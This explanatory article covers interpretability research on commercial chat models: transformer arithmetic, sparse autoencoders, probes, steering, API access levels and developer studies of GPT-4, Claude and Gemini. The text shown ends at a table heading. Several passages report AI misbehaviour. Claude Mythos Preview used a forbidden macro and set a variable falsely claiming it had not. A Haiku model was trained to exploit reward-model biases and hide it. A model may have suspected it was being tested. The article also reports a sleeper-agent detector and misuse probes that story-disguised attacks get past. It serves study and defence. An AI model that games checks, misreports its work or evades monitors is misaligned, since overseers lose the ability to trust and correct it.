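# What is known about the internal representations of ChatGPT and other commercial chat models

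## Internal representations and who can examine them

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue a text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called its internal representations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from these numbers. They study which numbers correspond to something a person could name, such as a country or a tendency to refuse, and how altering the numbers changes the output.

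For most commercial chat models, only the developer can run experiments on the internal representations. The developer keeps the model's parameters (its weights) on its own servers, and customers send text to an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Researchers call this a closed model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model, and read every intermediate number it computes.

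Public knowledge of the closed models' internals is therefore patchy. Some of it comes from the developers' own papers. Outsiders have inferred more from the answers and numbers that an API returns, from fine-tuning services and, in a few cases, from special access. Much of the rest is extrapolated from open-weight models.

### One prompt through a transformer

ChatGPT and Claude are both built on an architecture called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the transformer in equations. A toy example is enough to follow them. It uses the prompt "Is Lyon the capital of France?" and a model with one layer, three numbers per activation and three possible next words. Real models have dozens of layers, thousands of numbers per activation and a vocabulary of many thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.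 All the values below are invented.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table then replaces each token with a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position: the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to. (An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text.)

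Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the activation at the final question mark can take in something computed at "Lyon" and at "France". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately; Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites the stream. Both add to it, so the activation after L layers is a plain sum:

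h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

h(0) is the starting list, and a and m are what attention and the MLP add at each layer. If the starting list at the last position of the toy prompt is (1, 0, 0), attention adds (1, 0, −2) and the MLP adds (0, 1, 1), then the final activation is (2, 1, −1).

To produce a word, the model rescales the activation (a step the toy example leaves out) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. For each token, this means taking a dot product, which multiplies the activation and the token's list entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the token's logit, its score as a continuation of the text. If the list for "no" is (1, 1, 0), its logit is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. With (0, 0, −1) for "yes" and (0, −1, 0) for "maybe", the other logits are 1 and −1. A function called softmax turns the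 logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. That gives "no" about 87%, "yes" 12% and "maybe" under 2%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. The constant depends on the whole vocabulary, so an outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities cannot work it out. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of when open models can explain closed ones, that the constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The result, called the log-odds, equals the difference of the two logits, here 3 − 1 = 2. It also equals the dot product of the final activation with the list for "no" minus the list for "yes", which is (1, 1, 1) in the toy example. So a customer who obtains both log-probabilities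 has measured the closed model's final activation along that one direction only.

Someone who can see inside the model can also work out how much each part contributed to the same number. Because the stream is a sum, the log-odds of 2 in this invented example splits into 1 from the starting list, −1 from attention and 2 from the MLP. Attention pushed the result towards "yes", but the MLP outweighed it.

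### Why researchers look for directions

Early work looked for concepts in single neurons, meaning individual entries in the list of numbers inside an MLP. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable concept, but many respond strongly to several unrelated ones, a property called polysemanticity. There is even less reason to expect each entry in the residual stream to match one concept. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat the neuron as a unit of the computation, whereas nothing in the residual stream singles out one axis over another.

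Hence the interest in directions. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Reading one is again a dot product. Suppose that in the toy model the direction φ = (0.6, 0, −0.8) stands for "this text is about France". Its reading on the Lyon prompt is

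2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 2.0

A prompt asking whether Osaka is the capital of Japan might produce the activation (1, 2, 1), which gives a reading of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The direction clearly separates the two prompts, even though no single entry of the activation is "the France neuron".

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that models encode many more features than their activations have dimensions. For example, a plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it could hold three features if their directions were 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values leaves the right answer. When the first two are both active at strength 1, they interfere,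 and each projection is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once. It also produces polysemantic neurons, because any of the three features changes the activation's first entry. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two can be small.

This remains a hypothesis for large language models. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even where there are enough neurons for every feature. Researchers have also found representations that lie on curved surfaces and others that depend on nonlinear combinations, so not every concept is represented linearly. The survey treats linear features as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. A researcher who finds a direction for refusal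 has found one way to identify or influence refusal, and there may be others.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

Nobody hands the researcher φ. A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding directions without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small separate network that takes in an activation h and has to rebuild it from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. An encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the chosen directions weighted by those strengths. Training minimises

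‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the price of using more entries. A common variant drops the price and simply keeps the k largest strengths, with k usually somewhere between 32 and 150. A sparse autoencoder trained on the toy model might rebuild (2, 1, −1) as 2.0 × φ plus 1.4 × ψ, where ψ is a second direction, roughly (0.57, 0.71, 0.42).

The entries come unlabeled, so researchers or an automated pipeline collect the texts on which each one is most active and look for what they share. OpenAI researchers have applied the method to GPT-4 itself, though most of the publicly available dictionaries belong to open-weight models. Known problems include duplicate entries and specific entries that can take over some of the cases a general entry should cover, so that the general entry fails to activate on them. Barez and colleagues warn that many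 extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the output, so a label is tentative until someone tests it.

Probing starts with a property the researcher has already chosen. The researcher collects activations from prompts that have the property and prompts that do not, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe learns one weight per entry of the activation, so its weights form a direction in activation space. An expressive enough probe can score well by fitting accidental patterns in the data. The standard check is a control task, in which the researcher shuffles the labels at random, retrains the probe, and measures how much of the accuracy remains. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, the 95% is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

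Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The experimenter adds a multiple of some direction to the residual stream and observes what the model then writes. One way to find a direction that takes little computation is to take the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Arditi and colleagues (2024) used such differences to make open models more or less likely to refuse. Steering needs no retraining, but a direction that works on one kind of prompt, or in one model, may have no effect in another.

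### Present and used

A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Much careless writing about what a model "knows" comes from confusing the two.

In the toy example, the France direction gives a strong reading of 2.0 on the Lyon prompt. Subtracting 2.0 × φ from the activation deletes that direction and leaves (0.8, 1, 0.6). The log-odds of "no" over "yes" rise from 2 to 2.4, so the answer is still "no" even though the information the probe detected is gone. Deleting ψ instead leaves (1.2, 0, −1.6) and lowers the log-odds to −0.4, which changes the answer to "yes" and shows that ψ was the only one of the two features supporting "no".

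When done on real models, the first kind of experiment is called amnesic probing. Researchers remove whatever information the probe can find, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they instead copy the relevant part of an activation from one prompt into another and check whether the output changes to match. Both methods are harder to interpret in real models than in the toy example. A model may hold the same information in several places, so even if the answer is unchanged, the model may have been using the deleted copy. The deletion may also damage neighbouring features. A steering vector may produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own, so its success is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the behaviour.

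For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in its prompt. They built a detector from the difference in the model's activations between contrasting pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. Barez and colleagues report that the detector scored a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Such a monitor can be useful without explaining the model's behavior, but a claim about why a model refuses also needs evidence from an intervention.

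### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Everything described in the last three sections requires access to the model's activations, so what a person can do depends on what the developer lets them see. The terms for different levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its words. White-box access is full access, including to weights, activations and gradients (which measure how much a small change in each number would change the result), and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). The paper also uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to documents and background knowledge about how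 a system was built.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. It counts access to a model's raw reasoning trace, the working text the model writes before its answer, as black-box, which makes sense because the trace is still output. Access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning on one's own data count as grey-box, and fine-tuning with a training objective of one's own choosing counts as white-box.

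The two papers classify fine-tuning differently, but both count partial access to activations as grey-box. For questions about representations, the important distinction is whether someone can read activations. It is simplest to use "white-box" for access to activations, gradients or weights, and "grey-box" for access to only log-probabilities or fine-tuning.

### What outsiders can see in late 2026

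Outsiders depend most on log-probabilities, but OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, does not return them, according to the 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, their availability depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working text the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove all log-probability parameters unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol does not have that setting, so it does not return log-probabilities either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, and the guide implies but does not state that they can return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off.

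Chlenski and colleagues write that the Claude and GPT-5 families expose no log-probabilities. A user reports the same of the original GPT-5 models in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, but the claim is too broad for the later GPT-5 releases. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested the API systematically and got the log-probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when users requested two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return twenty. According to a third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, but gave an empty list when the developer required the answer in a fixed data format.

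Calculating the log-odds between two tokens requires both of their log-probabilities at the same point in the text. If an API returns only the chosen token's log-probability, users can't make the only clean measurement of the final activation that log-probabilities allow.

The statement by Chlenski and colleagues is the best evidence at hand for Claude. They did obtain log-probabilities from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Access seems to vary between Gemini models, since the same kind of request was refused for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to a user in the Google developer forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*. Neither source covers a Gemini model newer than the 2.5 generation.

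OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, the other grey-box route. *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's specification page, lists fine-tuning as not supported, so outsiders cannot repeat a fine-tuning experiment on a current OpenAI flagship. *Deprecations* records that OpenAI told its fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 that availability would change. According to the email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027 and nobody can after that, but models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. One user reports in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the choice had already shrunk to variants of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning.

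There is less evidence about reasoning traces. Sample code in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* requests GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning as encrypted content, which the customer's software can store but only OpenAI can read.

The table sets these findings beside two open-weight families. A dash marks a point that none of the sources above settles.

| Model | Text | Log-probabilities | Fine-tuning | Readable reasoning trace | Weights |
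|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | no | no | — | no |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | no | none announced | — | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes | implied by OpenAI's guide, with reasoning off | none announced | — | no |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | yes | some, in users' tests | no, by a user's account | encrypted in sample code for GPT-5.4 mini | no |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | top few tokens | existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | writes none | no |
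| GPT-4o | yes | top few tokens | no longer, by a user's account | writes none | no |
| Claude family | yes | no | — | — | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | yes | top few tokens | — | — | no |
| Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | yes | every token | yes | writes none | yes |

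## What developers have reported from inside GPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face none of these restrictions with their own models. Each has published at least one study of the activations in a chat model that its customers were using at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly wanted to find out what the activations represent. Google wanted to catch misuse using little compute, so its study has a lot on error rates and very little on features.

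### GPT-4's dictionary of 16 million entries

In June 2024, OpenAI announced a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries for GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They took activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features without too much specialisation in predicting the next token. They trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in passages of only 64 tokens each.

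Their autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, a rule they call TopK:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation, W_enc and W_dec are the weights of the encoder and decoder, b is a learned offset and z is the list of strengths. If the encoder computes strengths of 2.0, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and k is 2, the decoder receives 2.0, 1.4, 0 and 0. Training then only has to minimise the squared error between x and x̂.

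The older method underestimates the strengths because it adds a penalty of λ times their sum. Suppose an activation is exactly 2.0 times one direction of length 1. The strength s that minimises (2 − s)² + λs is 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the autoencoder gives a strength of 1.8 instead of 2.0. Gao and colleagues tested for this bias by keeping the same active entries and readjusting their strengths for the best fit. The strengths tended to rise in the older autoencoders but not in the TopK ones.

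Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead entries, which the researchers define as entries inactive for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the entries died. The researchers initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder (the same weights with rows and columns swapped) and added a training term that uses dead entries to model the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million entries were dead.

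Reconstruction improves predictably with size. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, Gao and colleagues fitted the error to the number of entries n and the number of active entries k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. With k = 128, the formula gives about 0.46 for a dictionary of 10,000 entries and 0.35 for one of 100,000. The second term does not contain n, so an error of about 0.18 would remain however large the dictionary became. This may be because the activations contain noise or other structure that a sparse dictionary cannot capture. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

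The squared error doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the model, so the researchers ran GPT-4 with the 16-million-entry reconstruction in place of the real activation. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This means that the dictionary misses a good part of what makes GPT-4 better than a model trained with much less compute. The compute comparison is more informative than the usual measure, which is how much of the damage from setting the activation to zero the reconstruction avoids. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on that measure, but zeroing the residual stream ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well.

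OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows some entries that seem meaningful, such as one active on phrases about people or things being flawed. OpenAI also says that many entries are active with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their usual concept, and that it had no good way to check an interpretation. Gao and colleagues describe a failed check, in which an automated test gave a high score to the explanation that a feature from earlier work was active on every "stop", although it was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

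They tested explanations mostly on GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller open model. In one test, they replaced every entry's strength with the value that a simple automatic explanation predicted. At best, GPT-2 still predicted text better than a table of word pairs would, but the explanations left most of the reconstruction unexplained. None of this shows what fraction of the GPT-4 dictionary is interpretable.

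OpenAI released its code, its GPT-2 small autoencoders, and a website for browsing the entries of the GPT-2 and GPT-4 dictionaries. It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders can look at the examples OpenAI computed but cannot run new text through the autoencoder. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features, and planned to test whether the features it had found were useful for monitoring and steering.

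OpenAI researchers later reported "persona" features in GPT-4o while studying why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave more broadly. The evidence reviewed here includes no OpenAI study of activations in the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families, though one may exist.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had published a similar study two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same version that customers used. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers used the older penalty on activation strengths, and about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were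 dead, leaving roughly 12 million live ones. OpenAI's dictionary had more live entries, despite having half as many entries in total.

One of the entries is labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge. To test such labels, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of a feature, some weak and some strong, and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each text matched the label. The texts with strong activations all matched well. The bridge feature activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions, so the label fits strong activations best. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge itself and not just to its name.

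The team picked the features in this test because they were easy to interpret, so the results do not carry over to a typical feature. The researchers also found features related to deception, security flaws in code and dangerous content. They caution against reading much into these, since a model can represent lying without tending to lie. They also report that features can cause the matching behaviour as well as respond to a concept, which labelling alone could not show.

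### A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes features and what later layers do with them, which a dictionary for one layer does not show. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed on an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*.

The researchers first build a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features of which only a few are active at a time. The one for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the real model and add error terms to correct the replacement's mistakes. They can then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the links show how strongly one feature affects another.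 Finally, they delete the weak links and manually group features with related meanings.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed into a "say Austin" group, which promotes the answer. There is also a shortcut that does not depend on working out the state.

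The graph describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values:

- When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened and the "say a capital" features barely changed. Haiku answered with the capitals of other states.
- When they inhibited the "capital" group, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features barely changed.
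- When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features represented California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests, because replacing the state should not have produced the new state's capital if Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Some swaps to places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the circuit is partly specific to states.

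The graph and the model agree in part automatically. The intervention holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer must match the graph. The researchers therefore rely mostly on changes in the final answer. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results.

A second circuit involved a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them and added a feature for "green", the probability of the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. So at least in this poem, the model had represented a candidate rhyme well before writing it. The researchers found such features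 in about half of the poems they studied.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published case studies come from those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture a small part of what the model does. The Dallas experiment shows that two-step reasoning happens inside Haiku, but not how often.

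### Claude's activations as text

Reading a graph of features takes skill and time. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces plain English instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt containing a placeholder. The researchers replace the placeholder's starting list of numbers with the activation, and the verbalizer writes a description. The second, the activation reconstructor, tries to recover the original activation from this description alone.

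The reconstructor stops at the layer that the original activation came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's own activation at that layer is its state after reading a fixed prompt containing a description, not the activation it is meant to reconstruct. A learned linear map plus an offset converts that state into the reconstruction.

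Training starts with examples. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries, from which both models learned what a description should look like. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to the target, while the reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

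FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gave an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The first stage typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up. But the summaries came from a prompt that asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text stopped, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. For example, a verbalizer might describe the model's processing in terms that Opus 4.5 tends to use.

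They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code, in which case rewording a description should have ruined the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Descriptions became more informative during training on Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in five tasks where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification task.

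The method's best result was helping to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the user's only plausible cue was the word "vodka". The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. Descriptions that were merely plausible would probably not have led them to those examples.

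Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also revisited the rabbit poem in Opus 4.6. They edited the description at the line break, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. The reconstructor turned the old and new descriptions into activations, and the researchers steered Opus with the difference between the two. Steering changed the rhyme about half the time and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, though some lines were garbled. However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have only promoted that word rather than changed a plan.

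Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Opus with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became much more common. The edit did not change the words "odd" and "even", so this is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice.

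Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean history, one description mentioned a royal chronicle that did not appear in the text. General themes were right more often than names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. These counts cover only statements about the prompt, which anyone can check against the text. There is no such check for statements about what Opus "suspects", and no reason to assume they are more reliable.

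A high FVE can also result from descriptions that quote the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions shared an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the original text, against 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the version with descriptions. Most of that score could therefore be achieved from the text alone, so FVE by itself is a poor guide to how much a description reveals about the model's processing. This criticism applies less to the standard version, which copies much less.

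Anthropic has tested the method on a task closer to its real use. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that behavior. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to find the root cause. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the natural language autoencoders were trained on later layers, their descriptions included individual biases but did not mention reward models. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its descriptions may reflect what that model had learned as well as the activation.

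Anthropic used the method in its checks before releasing Opus 4.6, partly to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a forbidden macro in a script and set a variable to indicate that it had not. The method's descriptions for that transcript referred to misleading a grader.

The computation required limits how widely anyone can apply this method. Each activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so the researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia processors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some training can be reused, since autoencoders trained for one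 model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of explained variance. Those versions closely resemble the original, so the result gives no reason to expect that an autoencoder trained for Claude, for example, would work on GPT.

### Probes on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. The probes had to distinguish these from legitimate security questions, which often look much the same. A second language model can also screen every prompt for misuse, but this may double the cost of running the service. A probe costs far less because it uses activations the chat model has already computed.

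The main difficulty was detecting attacks in long prompts. A basic linear probe scores every token and takes the average. If an attack takes up 50 tokens scoring +10 each, inside a million tokens of harmless code scoring −1 each, the average is still about −1, and the probe lets the prompt through. Taking the highest score instead would catch the attack, but any of the million harmless tokens could also score high by accident. The probe the researchers chose computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less effect.

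The table gives some of their results on prompts that differed from the training data. "Disguised attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The weighted error combines these columns with several others and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
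|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The selected probe largely solved the length problem even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training a probe directly on long ones worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Attackers who disguise a request as a story still get past the selected probe more than 40% of the time. Its low weighted error doesn't reveal this because that measure depends mostly on false alarms. Flash and Pro did better on disguised attacks but still missed at least a fifth of them.

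Kramár and colleagues describe their probe's performance as comparable to that of the language models, which is fair given the wide error bars on many of the results. They also write that one variant outperforms all the language models, but their figures don't support this, because the variant's weighted error of 2.50% was higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though here too the error bars overlap. The researchers say their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini.

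The study provides limited evidence about Gemini's representations. It shows that a middle layer contains enough information to tell many attacks from harmless prompts. The researchers did not intervene on that information, because a monitor did not require it, so it remains unknown whether Gemini itself relies on the information when producing an answer.

### Checking a developer's findings from outside

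Outsiders usually can't repeat these experiments, because the weights of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are private, as are the dictionaries and verbalizers trained on them. Templeton and colleagues left out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some plots, for reasons of safety and competition. In the language-switching case, outsiders had access to neither Anthropic's training data, which held the deciding evidence, nor the early versions of the model that had the bug.

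Outsiders can sometimes test at least the behaviour. Anyone can give Opus 4.6 the prompt about rewards for even numbers, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public API. They attribute this to sampling settings and note that small changes to the prompt also change the result. This doesn't refute the steering experiment, because the effect did occur under the conditions used there. But an outsider would fail to reproduce the behaviour, and would have had no way of knowing why if the researchers hadn't mentioned it.

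Cherry-picking is a more general worry. It does little harm to the Dallas result, because a single hand-picked circuit is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. It matters much more for claims about how many features are meaningful or how often a method works, where readers depend on the developer to report failures. Lindsey and colleagues did so by estimating that their method worked on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. OpenAI's browser for GPT-4 features lets readers look at features that nobody selected for a paper.

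Developers also use their own models as judges. Claude 3 Opus rated the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditing reports. For the audits, the researchers added a rule to the grading instructions that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is the kind their new method supplies. They added it because the earlier instructions undervalued such evidence, and they checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand. Still, the comparison would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the method had written the rules.

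Outsiders can check more of a developer's work when the developer releases its method. Anthropic published its training code for natural language autoencoders, trained versions for several open models, and a website for trying them, built with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Researchers can repeat the procedure on an open model and count the false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also credit another researcher, Chalnev, with independently arriving at a very similar design, which makes it less likely that the method depends on an unreported detail of Anthropic's setup. Google's paper also includes experiments on open models and public data.

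Outside reviewers can catch other kinds of errors, such as a missing control or a table that contradicts the text. The GPT-4 study passed peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and Anthropic had people comment on an early manuscript of the natural language autoencoder paper. But reviewers who only read a manuscript can miss errors that rerunning the experiment would reveal.

Anthropic also reported a finding in Claude using another method, the Jacobian lens. Researchers have tried to replicate the finding in Qwen, whose weights are public. A replication tests the method and shows whether a second model has the same property, but an outsider would still need access to Claude's activations to confirm what Anthropic reported about them.

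## What the numbers returned by an API reveal

In early 2024, two research teams used the scores returned by OpenAI's API to measure the width of the residual stream in its models, meaning how many numbers each activation contains. OpenAI had not published this information. One team also recovered the unembedding matrix, the last layer of weights, for two older models. OpenAI and Google have since restricted the API features involved, but the algebra behind the measurements still shows how much output scores can reveal about a model's internals.

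### Why the scores reveal the width

The unembedding matrix W turns the final activation h into logits. It has one row for each token and d columns, where d is the model's width. The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, while d is usually a few thousand at most, so a full set of 100,000 logits depends on only the d numbers in h.

The table shows the responses of an invented model with four tokens and d = 2 to three prompts, whose final activations are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, −3).

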